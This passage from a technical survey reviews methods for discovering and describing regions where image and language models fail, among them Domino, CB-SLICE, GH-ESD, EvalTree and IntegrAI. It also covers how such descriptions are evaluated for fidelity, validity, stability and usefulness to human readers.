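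With Spotlight, an analyst had to look at the examples and guess what they shared. The third step automates this. Eyuboglu and colleagues motivate it with models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some had learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without drains. A physician would immediately understand this group of patients, but hospital data may not record which X-rays show a drain.

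Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases to test Domino. In each case, a model did badly on a known group of images or brain recordings. The group was rare, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the model relied on. Domino identified the group in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

Domino also needs the true label to assign an example to a group. Developers with labelled data have it, but a doctor can't check whether a new patient belongs to "collapsed lungs without chest drains" before knowing whether the lung has collapsed, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The doctor can check only for "no chest drain", and that group includes many healthy patients for whom the model is right.

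### Naming attributes first

When a method clusters images first and describes the clusters afterward, a cluster may have no simple description. *PRIME* (2023) therefore reverses the order. It tags the images with the concepts they show, looks for combinations of tags on which the model often fails, and turns these combinations into descriptions. *PRIME* argues that distance in a network's feature space can be a misleading guide to similarity in meaning. It reports that its descriptions fit the images in a group better than earlier methods' descriptions do, and apply less often to images outside the group.

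Once the data is tagged, the search is the same as for conjunctions in tabular data, and it also produces too many candidates. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, HiBug2, a tag-based system from 2025, returned 3,666 slices: 183 with one attribute, 713 with two and 2,770 with three. Tags also omit the relations between objects. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't show whether the bicycle or the person is in front.

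In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply an attribute search to image generators, whose inputs are written prompts. Their vocabulary has 758 entities, such as "dog", and 437 attributes, such as "jumping". The search tries each entity alone, then with one attribute, then with two, and generates 25 images per prompt. A multimodal language model looks at each image and chooses the closest word from a list. A prompt fails if fewer than 80% of these choices match it. The search builds each prompt from the attributes, so nobody has to judge whether the prompt fits the description, but the method still needs a judge for the images.

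About 7.36 million combinations are possible, so the search skips every extension of a prompt that has failed. If "dog" fails, for example, it never tries "jumping dog". This assumes that adding attributes makes a prompt harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions ("a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry") but consider them rare.

The search found 247,430 failing prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for the newer SDXL Turbo. The newer model has the higher count because it did better on single entities. It failed on 91 of them, compared with 162 for the older model, so the search skipped fewer of its longer prompts. Some failures will also be due to chance. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a generator that draws an object correctly 85% of the time has about a 16% chance of falling below the limit with 25 images. A developer can read any one failing prompt but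 not all 247,430, so the 162 failing entities are probably more useful.

### Finding slices in the model's own concepts

In these systems, the words come from outside the examined model. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such words may have little to do with how the model reached its prediction. They instead examine concept bottleneck models, which predict in two stages. The first estimates the probability that each named concept, such as "medium size", appears in the image. The second computes the label from those probabilities alone, so an analyst can overwrite one and see how the label changes.

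CB-SLICE takes the validation images that the model misclassified and proceeds as follows:

1. Score each concept by how much the predicted label depends on it, average the scores over the misclassified images of each class, and keep the concepts with the highest averages.
2. Cluster the misclassified images by the model's estimates for these concepts, using a Gaussian mixture model. Extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose members share both their true concepts and their predicted ones.
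3. For each cluster, find the concepts whose overwriting most changes an image's probability of belonging to it. These become the keywords, each marked as present or absent.

If the model gives concept i the probability ĉᵢ, the score in the first step is

(1 − ĉᵢ) × D(label if absent, original label) + ĉᵢ × D(label if present, original label)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of label probabilities. Suppose that the probability of "waterbird" is 0.2 if a size concept is absent, 0.9 if it is present, and in proportion between them. With ĉᵢ = 0.5 the score is about 0.40 bits. With ĉᵢ = 0.99 it is only about 0.02, even if the concept is really absent and this mistake causes the wrong label. The score can therefore rank a concept low because the model is confidently wrong about it. In the researchers' tests, however, selecting concepts this way gave better slices than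 using them all.

The tests used four image datasets with known error groups, such as landbirds photographed over water. For each known group, precision at 10 is the share of that group among the ten most typical members of the best-matching cluster. These are the results for one of the two ways of training the concept models:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
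| Birds on land or water | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Faces | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

GEORGE is an older method that clusters each class by the network's features. CB-SLICE did best on three datasets and about as well as GEORGE on the fourth. But the concept lists already included the traits that defined the known groups, such as the background behind the birds, blonde hair and the colour red. The tests do not show how the method would handle a trait missing from the list, and Konforti and colleagues name incomplete concepts as a limitation.

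The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues list a precision of 1.00 for Domino on the bird photographs. Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 on an ordinary network and 0.72 on the concept model in the table, but they drew their validation images from the training set, where the problem groups are rare, which probably made the groups harder to find.

CB-SLICE's keywords can distinguish errors caused by a wrong concept from errors made when the concepts were correct. In the task of adding two digits, the model misread some 3s on the right as 2s and gave 5 as the sum of 3 and 3. In other clusters, every keyword was correct but the second stage still chose the wrong label, usually because the combination was rare in training. For example, blond men without a big nose occurred at a rate of about 1.5%, compared with about 22% for women with the same two traits. More training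 examples of the rare combination might fix this kind of error, while fixing the addition errors requires better digit recognition.

Because the method clusters only misclassified images, its keywords describe what the errors have in common but don't show where errors are frequent. In one cluster, the model had mistaken landbirds in front of a lake for waterbirds. But it classified about 80% of landbirds pictured against water correctly, so a user who rejected its predictions on all such images would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

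### Proposing hypotheses and checking them

GH-ESD begins with sentences and looks for evidence afterwards. Zhang and colleagues designed it for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Such models can fail on one object in a picture and succeed on the rest, so the method checks each object separately:

1. Ask a large language model what makes the task difficult. For bicycles, its answers might include "bicycle at night".
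2. Have a vision-language model caption parts of sampled images. Extract the attributes that recur in these captions and rewrite them as further hypotheses.
3. Grade how well each object fits each hypothesis, using the "yes" and "no" scores. The objects include those that the detector missed and those it reported by mistake.
4. Keep a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the grade rises.

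In the last step, the method sorts the objects graded above 0.5 and slides a window along them. It fits a straight line to error against grade in each window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This test is weak because a single error can be enough to pass it. Suppose a window holds five objects with grades of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the detector fails only on the last. The slope is 2, ten times the threshold. The test could also reject a real gap. If a detector fails on 60% of night-time bicycles regardless of how clearly they fit the hypothesis, there is no trend for the test to detect.

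Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. Its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slopes, and the result remained stable after correction for multiple tests. Both versions test the hypotheses on the data at hand, so checking them on new images would still be worthwhile.

To evaluate such methods, the researchers built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 photographs. They collected the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Three computer-vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, half of them for detection, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to slices. For every object outside the slices, the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer.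 Every remaining error therefore belongs to a slice that experts could describe, so the benchmark is easier than real data with scattered errors.

In detection, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. At five examples per slice, the gap almost disappeared, with 0.78 against 0.77 when HiBug2 used the same large language model. The gap was larger for the descriptions. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, of which 74% were related to an expert slice, and together they matched 90% of the expert slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, and the corresponding figures were 36% and 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relatedness and had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own phrasing.

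The hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge had a precision of 0.62 on their own, while those from the captions had only 0.21. Most of the success therefore came from guesses about what is hard for detectors in general. Such guesses are a good source of candidates, but they may miss a weakness specific to one model.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verified description "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to retrain a detector, giving more weight to images that matched it. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images. The weighted version also used a different training objective, so the description may not account for the whole gain.

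### Weaknesses of language models

No fixed list of attributes covers everything a person can type into a language model. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a benchmark (a set of test questions with a result for each) and ask which skills the questions require. They define a weakness profile as a set of sentences, each naming a skill at which the model does badly. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that need trigonometry.

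EvalTree builds a hierarchy of skills in four steps:

1. A language model names the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each skill description into a point, so that similar skills lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, until every branch ends in a single question.
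4. Working upwards, a language model summarises the skills below each branching point in one sentence.

The clustering doesn't use the model's results, so unlike Domino it can't form a group just because the model failed on its members. The method uses the results only to find weak branches, with a binomial test against a chosen accuracy τ. If τ is 60% and the model is right on 16 of a branch's 40 questions, the branch counts as weak, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 16 or fewer right with a probability of about 0.008.

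The method reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at the four basic operations, the search skips "algebra" as too broad and may report "abstract algebra" instead. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches tested and suggest adjusting τ instead. Lowering τ makes false findings rarer but does not set a known limit on them.

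In EvalTree, a branch and the sentence describing it can cover different questions. Clustering determines which questions belong to the branch and enter the binomial test, while the sentence covers any question that a judge decides fits it. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a language model decide which questions in a separate test set require the named skill, then measure accuracy on those. They also generate artificial results with lower scores on certain skills and compare the resulting descriptions with these planted weaknesses. They report that EvalTree found weaknesses more precisely and completely than two earlier methods. In another experiment, training on data written to address the weaknesses EvalTree found in mathematics raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematical reasoning data.

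### Asking a person which errors belong together

A person can also act as the judge during the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London. A search might next ask whether a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, which the model also got wrong. An annotator confirms that the two errors are the same kind, and the search uses each judgment to choose the next question.

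The researchers tested the idea on online comments, using features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a classifier on the annotations to recognise members of a slice. Requesting annotations for the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than requesting them for random comments. The classifier recognised slices defined by identity words, such as "female" and "christian", after a few hundred annotations. Slices defined by readers' reactions were harder to recognise, and for "sad", 1,000 annotations brought no significant improvement.

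For the slice "disagree", the best classifier was 85.8% accurate with 250 annotations out of a possible 12,504. This figure is hard to interpret without the size of the slice. If four in five comments lie outside it, a classifier that always answers "outside" is 80% accurate. People had also defined the slices in advance, so the experiment tested how few annotations a classifier needs to learn a known category.

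The result is a procedure that decides whether a comment belongs to a region but doesn't describe the region in a sentence. A computer can apply it to any comment, but people can't read it, which is the opposite of a caption's weakness. A developer would still need to look at the comments in the region and name it.

### Finding the missing fact behind one question

Much of the work on knowledge gaps in language models concerns single questions. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question ten times and compute the entropy of its answers. If the entropy is high, a second language model uses the ten answers to classify the cause as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge in the first model, or both. If knowledge is missing, the second model also identifies the missing fact.

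The question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 is ambiguous, because Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen held it after that. In the other case, a fact is missing. Of ten answers to a question about the energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight, half began with electrical energy and half with chemical energy. According to the second model, the missing fact was that a battery stores chemical energy.

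Nan and colleagues checked the two steps indirectly. When they made the questions clearer, Llama 3's entropy fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. The drop was larger for ambiguous questions, as expected, but the difference is modest. Part of both drops may come from selection, because questions chosen for high entropy tend to score lower when asked again.

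To check the named facts, the researchers searched the web for each one and added a short passage about it to the question. On uncertain physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3's rose only from 28% to 35%. GPT-4o's percentages would fit a sample of just 54 questions. The baseline had no added text, so a passage found by searching for the question itself might have helped as much. Of 40 physics and chemistry questions the researchers inspected, 23 still had wrong answers with the added passages, usually because of faulty logic or calculation.

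A missing fact could define a region, such as all questions whose answer depends on how a battery stores energy. Finding such regions would require collecting the missing facts from many questions, grouping them as EvalTree groups skills, and checking whether the model fails on other questions that need the same fact. The method would still miss confident errors, because ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy.

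### Scoring questions without describing them

Other systems return only a score or a category for each question. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowledge gap as the difference between knowing and not knowing how to answer a query, and in practice measures it by whether the model's sampled answers are right. The method computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would change to reduce a loss based on its output. It compares the number of independent directions in the gradient with the number in the model's internal activity.

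The count is smooth. In one version, each direction counts as its strength divided by that of the strongest, so strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8/4 = 2. A small classifier, trained on questions with known results, takes the ratio of the two counts in every layer as input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was 83.0% accurate at predicting whether the model could answer questions typed into a search engine, compared with 77.1% for the best alternative. On a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, however, an older classifier was more accurate (75.9% against 72.7%).

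Wang and colleagues also colour each token of an answer by its score. In correct solutions to arithmetic problems, high scores appeared mainly at key steps such as "multiply", but in an incorrect one they were spread across the text from a unit conversion onwards. This shows where the difficulty lies within one answer, but not what kind of question causes it.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, work with models whose internals are hidden. They sort questions into three states, "know", "unknow" and an intermediate one they call "sciolism", meaning partial knowledge. A separate network learns to predict a confidence score, which during training is

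p if the answer is right, and 1 − p if it is wrong

where p is the probability that the language model gave to its own answer. A confident right answer scores near 1 and a confident wrong one near 0. But the formula behaves oddly for hesitant mistakes. A wrong answer with p = 0.2 scores 0.8, the same as a right answer with p = 0.8, although it should count as ignorance or partial knowledge. How often this matters depends on how often p falls well below 0.5.

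Such scores could still help to find regions, even where nobody knows the right answers. A developer could average them over each branch of an EvalTree hierarchy to find described groups of questions with high estimated ignorance. These groups may differ from the ones with high error.

### False and irrelevant captions

A caption can read well but describe its region incorrectly. For one cluster of women whom a model had misclassified, Konforti and colleagues report that Domino's captioning step returned "man" and another captioning method returned "native". They selected this example, so it does not show how common such errors are. A judge could catch them by checking the caption against images from inside and outside the cluster.

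Irrelevant traits in a caption are harder to notice. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of dog photographs, and 90 of the 100 photographs in an error cluster show grass. The caption "dogs on grass" fits the cluster, but if 88% of all the dog photographs show grass, it explains almost nothing about the errors. The model might instead struggle with dogs seen from behind. New photographs can test both explanations. An error rate of 10% on new photographs of dogs on grass, the same as the overall rate for dogs, would count against the caption. An error rate of 45% on new photographs of dogs seen from behind would support the other explanation.

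The new inputs must also separate the named trait from others that usually occur with it. If all the rear views came from one dimly lit shelter, more photographs from that shelter would support "dogs from behind" and "dogs in dim light" equally. Generated images could vary viewing angle and lighting separately, though a vision model may also fail on a generated image because it looks artificial.

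In such a test, the judge's errors can hide a real gap. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 new photographs fit a description, and the model errs on half of them but on only 10% of the rest. A judge that accepts 90% of the fitting photographs and 5% of the others will accept 180 that fit and 490 that don't. The model's error rate on the accepted photographs will then be about 21%, so the region will look much less serious than it is, even though the description is accurate. Checking a sample of the accepted photographs by hand would reveal the problem.

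## Testing whether a description is accurate and useful

A description can correctly identify where a model is unreliable and still be useless to its readers. It can also reflect a pattern that disappears in new data. Researchers therefore need separate tests of fidelity, validity, stability and benefit.

### Four tests and their measures

Fidelity compares the region a description names with the target region it is meant to describe:

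precision = share of the named region that lies in the target region

recall = share of the target region that lies in the named region

In the opening section's example, a rule covered 120 patients, including 80 of the 100 with high uncertainty scores. Its precision was therefore 67% and its recall 80%.

Validity concerns fresh data. A simple measure is

gap = accuracy on all new inputs − accuracy on new inputs that fit the description

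High fidelity does not guarantee a gap on new patients. A rule may exactly match the worst of many groups, but if that group had the most errors only by chance, the gap will be about zero.

To test stability, analysts repeat the whole procedure on resampled data, or on a model retrained from a different random start. They then compare the resulting regions on a common set of inputs:

overlap = inputs in both regions / inputs in at least one of them

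If one run returns "age 75+" and another returns "age 75+ and no test", the first region contains 250 of the invented hospital's patients and the second contains 50 of those 250, so their overlap is 0.2. Comparing regions is fairer than comparing wording, because two different rules may select the same patients.

A description is useful if it helps readers do something better than they would without it. To test this, researchers can compare the decisions of people who received the description with those of people who did not, or ask both groups to predict where the model will fail.

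### An accurate description that makes decisions worse

If the hospital counts an error rate above 30% as a gap, the rule "age 75+ and no test" has perfect precision and recall, because it covers exactly the one group above that limit. If the model is wrong for 20 of the next 50 patients the rule covers, the rule is valid too, because their 40% error rate is still above the limit.

The doctors read the rule and stop using the model for these patients. If doctors working alone are wrong for 46% of them, errors rise from 20 to 23. The rule also leaves out tested patients over 75, for whom the model's error rate is 25%. If doctors alone are wrong for 20% of those patients, ignoring the model would prevent ten errors among 200 such patients.

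Whether a reader should override a model depends on how its error rate compares with their own and on what else they can do. For example, a rule describing where a model is unreliable would be more useful to doctors if it led them to order a missing blood test.

### Planted blind spots

To measure recall, researchers must know all of a model's unreliable regions, which is rarely possible with a real model. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore train models with known blind spots. A blind spot is a group of images that share a recognisable trait and on which the model does much worse.

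The SpotCheck framework generates pictures of simple shapes that vary in size, colour, texture and background. A neural network learns to tell whether a picture contains a square. To plant a blind spot, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and give every training picture with that combination the wrong label. The test pictures keep their correct labels. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

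A discovered group belongs to a true blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures come from that blind spot. The method has found a true blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's pictures. The discovery rate is the share of true blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of discovered groups that belong to no true blind spot.

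Suppose a blind spot consists of 100 zebra photographs, and a method returns three groups. The first has 50 photographs, 45 of them from the blind spot. The second has 45, with 40 from the blind spot, and the third has 40, with 15 from the blind spot. The first two groups have precisions of 0.90 and 0.89 and together contain 85% of the blind spot, so the method has found it. The third has a precision of 0.38 and belongs to no blind spot, so one of the three groups is a false discovery, and the false discovery rate is one third.

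Plumb and colleagues also introduced a discovery method of their own, PlaneSpot:

1. Take the model's last-layer features for all images of one class and compress them to two dimensions.
2. Add the model's confidence as a third coordinate, with an adjustable weight.
3. Cluster the points with a Gaussian mixture model.
4. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Researchers compared PlaneSpot with three earlier methods on 100 models, each with one to three blind spots. They then planted blind spots in 90 models trained on everyday photographs and kept the 65 that had learned all the intended blind spots. For the photographs, they lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

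| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false discovery rates leave out models for which a method found nothing, which makes methods that often find nothing look better than they are. On photographs, even the best method missed about half the blind spots. The researchers could not compute false discovery rates for photographs, because the models may also have had natural blind spots that nobody knew about.

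Many failures on the synthetic pictures came from merging blind spots. If a method puts two equally large blind spots into one group, the group's precision is only 0.5 for each, so SpotCheck counts neither as found. The thresholds for photographs are lower, and an exact merger of this kind would count as finding both, which makes the low rates there more striking. All the methods did worse when a model had more blind spots, and all except Spotlight did worse on narrower ones in the synthetic tests.

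Settings also mattered, since two settings of Spotlight did equally well on average but differed in whether they found broad or narrow blind spots. The researchers tuned each method on another 20 models whose blind spots they knew, but a developer can't do this with a real model because its blind spots aren't known in advance.

These tests are probably also easier than real ones because a model that is wrong on almost every picture in a region is easier to catch than one that is wrong on 40%. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones. Experts can instead define slices from a model's real errors, as Zhang and colleagues had them do for GH-ESD. But *HiBug2* (2025) argues that error slices have no ground truth, because people may define and label the same group of images in very different ways.

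### What people conclude from a slice

Many slice discovery methods return only groups of images and leave a person to work out what they share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reach correct conclusions. The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning or a related field. The model detected objects in photographs, and the researchers did not plant any errors.

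Each participant saw 12 slices, each shown as 20 photographs of one kind of object, such as giraffes or broccoli. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's errors, and participants did not know which. For each slice, they described a group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

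To check each of the 180 descriptions, the researchers then ranked other photographs by similarity to it and picked out by hand up to 40 that fitted. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found the minimum of 15 photographs for 136 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, of 20 |
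|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The share of correct descriptions differed with statistical significance only between Domino and random errors. For the number of fitting photographs, both Domino and PlaneSpot differed significantly from random errors. PlaneSpot had found more planted blind spots than Domino in photographs, but it did not lead people to more correct descriptions. A method's rank at finding planted blind spots may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps a reader.

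Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the images in a slice clearly belonged together. Among descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% overall. This is probably because these methods select errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would make the model look wrong on all such images.

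Konforti and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers first examine slices whose members lie close together and share the same wrong prediction. They measure closeness differently from the human study, so that study's result does not refute their suggestion. But their ranking does not account for how often the model is right on similar images.

Readers also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three people described each slice, and all three meant the same group for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and three different groups for 30%. All three described one slice as "broccoli on pizza", but for most slices the description depended partly on who wrote it.

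The checks were sometimes rough. If a model is 70% accurate on a group, its accuracy on 15 photographs from that group will by chance be at least 20 points lower about 5% of the time. The researchers also had to leave out 44 descriptions, which probably covered many of the rarest groups.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Mozannar and colleagues built a complete procedure, called IntegrAI, for finding regions, describing them and teaching them to users. It looks for places where people should change how they use the model, which are not always places where the model often errs. The researchers first record how people decide alone and when they choose the model's answer. They then score a region by

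gain = Σ (loss under people's present habits − loss if they follow one rule throughout the region)

The rule for a region is either "use the model" or "ignore the model". Suppose a region has 100 images, of which people working alone get 30 wrong and the model gets 10 wrong. If people ignore the model there, advising them to use it gains 20 correct answers. If they already use it, the advice gains nothing, so the region is not worth teaching.

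Each region is a stretched ball around a point in a space that represents both the input and the model's output. The search adjusts the centre, the radius and the weight of each dimension to maximise the gain. It penalises regions that are too small or too large, and those where the better choice varies between examples. After adding a region, it searches again for what remains.

A language model then puts the region into words:

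1. Give the language model 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and ask for a description that separates them.
2. Find the outside example most similar to the description and the inside example least similar to it.
3. Add both to the examples, ask for a new description, and repeat.

For a region of night-time highways without cars, the first description did not mention the lack of cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent. A counterexample showing a busy street at night led to the wording "clear and uncongested highway". In a test on photographs of single objects, examples from outside the region narrowed one description from "fruit" to "apple".

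The regions themselves had low fidelity. In simulations with known regions, the researchers measured fidelity with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. It mostly scored higher than other methods, but Domino did better on road images, with 0.05.

Users learn one region per lesson. They first answer an example from the region, with the model's answer available, then find out whether they and the model were right. Next they see the region's description, the advice, how accurate people and the model are in the region, and a gallery of further examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

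The researchers tested this with paid online participants on two tasks. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with 50 people in each group and 20 images per condition. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. All participants received general information about the model.

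| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person and model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person and model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice shown on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, with advice shown on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After examples from Domino's regions, without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

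On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The examples from Domino's regions did not raise it significantly. But the two taught groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the study does not show that the descriptions taught people more than examples alone.

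On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5's explanations often already expressed uncertainty and because the model was far more accurate than the participants. An average participant would benefit from ignoring the model only where its accuracy falls below about 53%, so ignoring it would not help in a region with 60% accuracy, even though that would be a clear weakness for this model.

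### Predicting the model's failures

There appear to be few human studies from 2025 and 2026. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) re-examined the exam-question result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They point out that a person may correctly recognise that the model will fail but be unable to answer the question unaided, in which case team accuracy stays the same even though the person has learned something. They therefore measured whether people could predict the model's failures instead.

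Twenty participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, studied the descriptions from the earlier study, then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant. However, there was no control group that went without the descriptions, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends after many online workers misunderstood the task in a pilot.

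Results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that where accuracy fell, people seemed to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply.

They also tested the descriptions themselves. They grouped exam questions by subject and school mathematics problems by skill, and counted a group as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then tested whether several methods could rediscover these patterns, using a language model to score each match from 1 to 5. IntegrAI scored between 2.4 and 3.3. A description with a score of 3 often leaves out key aspects of the pattern.

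IntegrAI scored 2.4 on GPT-3.5's errors in exam mathematics. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored 4.5, but it had no such advantage on some other models' errors. The score ignores any false patterns a method returns, so it measures recall but not precision.

The patterns also depended on the model. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Users who had learned the older model's weaknesses would need to learn the newer model's after an upgrade.

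Other recent work with people is more exploratory. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used an interactive tool to inspect slices from a car detector. One expert broadened a description from "red bus" to "bus", and another noticed that some apparent errors were cars the labellers had missed. These cases show how people can correct descriptions, but not whether the corrections led to better decisions.

### Whether shorter descriptions are easier to use

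Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Researchers can test it with experts on the real task, with lay people on a simpler task, or with a formal measure used in place of human studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly where studies with people have already supported them.

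A description's length is a common stand-in for the effort of reading it. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) measure that effort by the number of conditions in a rule, and search for the shortest rule under which a model's prediction stays the same with high probability. They tested their rules on simulated users, so their results don't show whether shorter rules are easier for people. Average leaf error rate, the score for trees described earlier, doesn't involve readers either.

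Short descriptions are preferable because people have to remember them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that descriptions be simple, help users decide what to do, and concern common or serious behaviour. A shorter description can still be harder to use. Barlow's condition "feature 1456 below 0.3641" is shorter than its translation, "purses without a visible buckle", but nobody can apply it by eye.

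A description also needs more than familiar words to be useful. In the traffic-light study, the general information included the model's accuracy on images with one to four traffic lights, which was only 62%. "Images with one to four traffic lights" is short and familiar, but users can't apply it without first deciding whether the image contains a traffic light, which is the task they need help with.

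A more direct test adapts Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. Readers would instead use a description to decide whether a new input falls in the described region. The description is interpretable for those readers if they usually decide correctly with the time and information they have.

This test can reverse a ranking based on fidelity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are in the target region, and a short phrase fits exactly those patients. Readers using the phrase correctly identify 70 of them but also include 90 others, so its precision in use is 44% and its recall is 70%. A longer rule covers 90 patients, 80 of them in the target region, and readers apply it without mistakes. It is the better description for these readers because its precision in use is 89% and its recall is 80%.

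### Formulas, trees, prototypes and sentences compared

Evidence may exist for the cells marked "not searched", since the table does not rest on a search for it.

| Form | Fidelity | Validity on fresh data | Stability | Benefit to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Siegl and colleagues recovered a planted subgroup with one of three performance measures | Sutton and colleagues found large errors for 1.7% of materials inside a rule, 12.8% overall | Sutton and colleagues found that rule in four of six data splits | not searched |
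| Trees | Barlow found 43% of planted blind spots in synthetic pictures and 9% in photographs (Plumb and colleagues) | not searched | not searched | not searched |
| Prototypes and clusters | PlaneSpot found 88% and 48% in the same tests | 49% of readers' descriptions were correct with PlaneSpot, 73% with Domino (Johnson and colleagues) | not searched | CLUE's examples helped students predict a model's certainty |
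| Sentences | IntegrAI scored 2.4 to 3.3 out of 5 against known patterns (Stringham and colleagues) | Zeng and colleagues checked EvalTree's sentences on separate questions | not searched | Lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points on traffic lights but not on exam questions (Mozannar and colleagues) |

The rows can't be used to rank the four forms, because most of the studies used different data and targets. Barlow and PlaneSpot were tested on the same blind spots, but they used different image features, so PlaneSpot's lead does not show that clusters describe regions better than trees. A fairer experiment would express one region as a formula, a tree, a set of examples and a sentence, show each version to a different group of readers, and ask all the groups to classify the same new inputs.

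## Proposals for a formal definition and where they conflict

Comparing formulas, trees, examples and sentences fairly requires a shared definition of a knowledge gap, and researchers do not appear to have agreed on one. In 2022 Plumb and colleagues observed that researchers had worked more on new methods for finding blind spots than on formalising the problem. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have added rival definitions.

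### The general form

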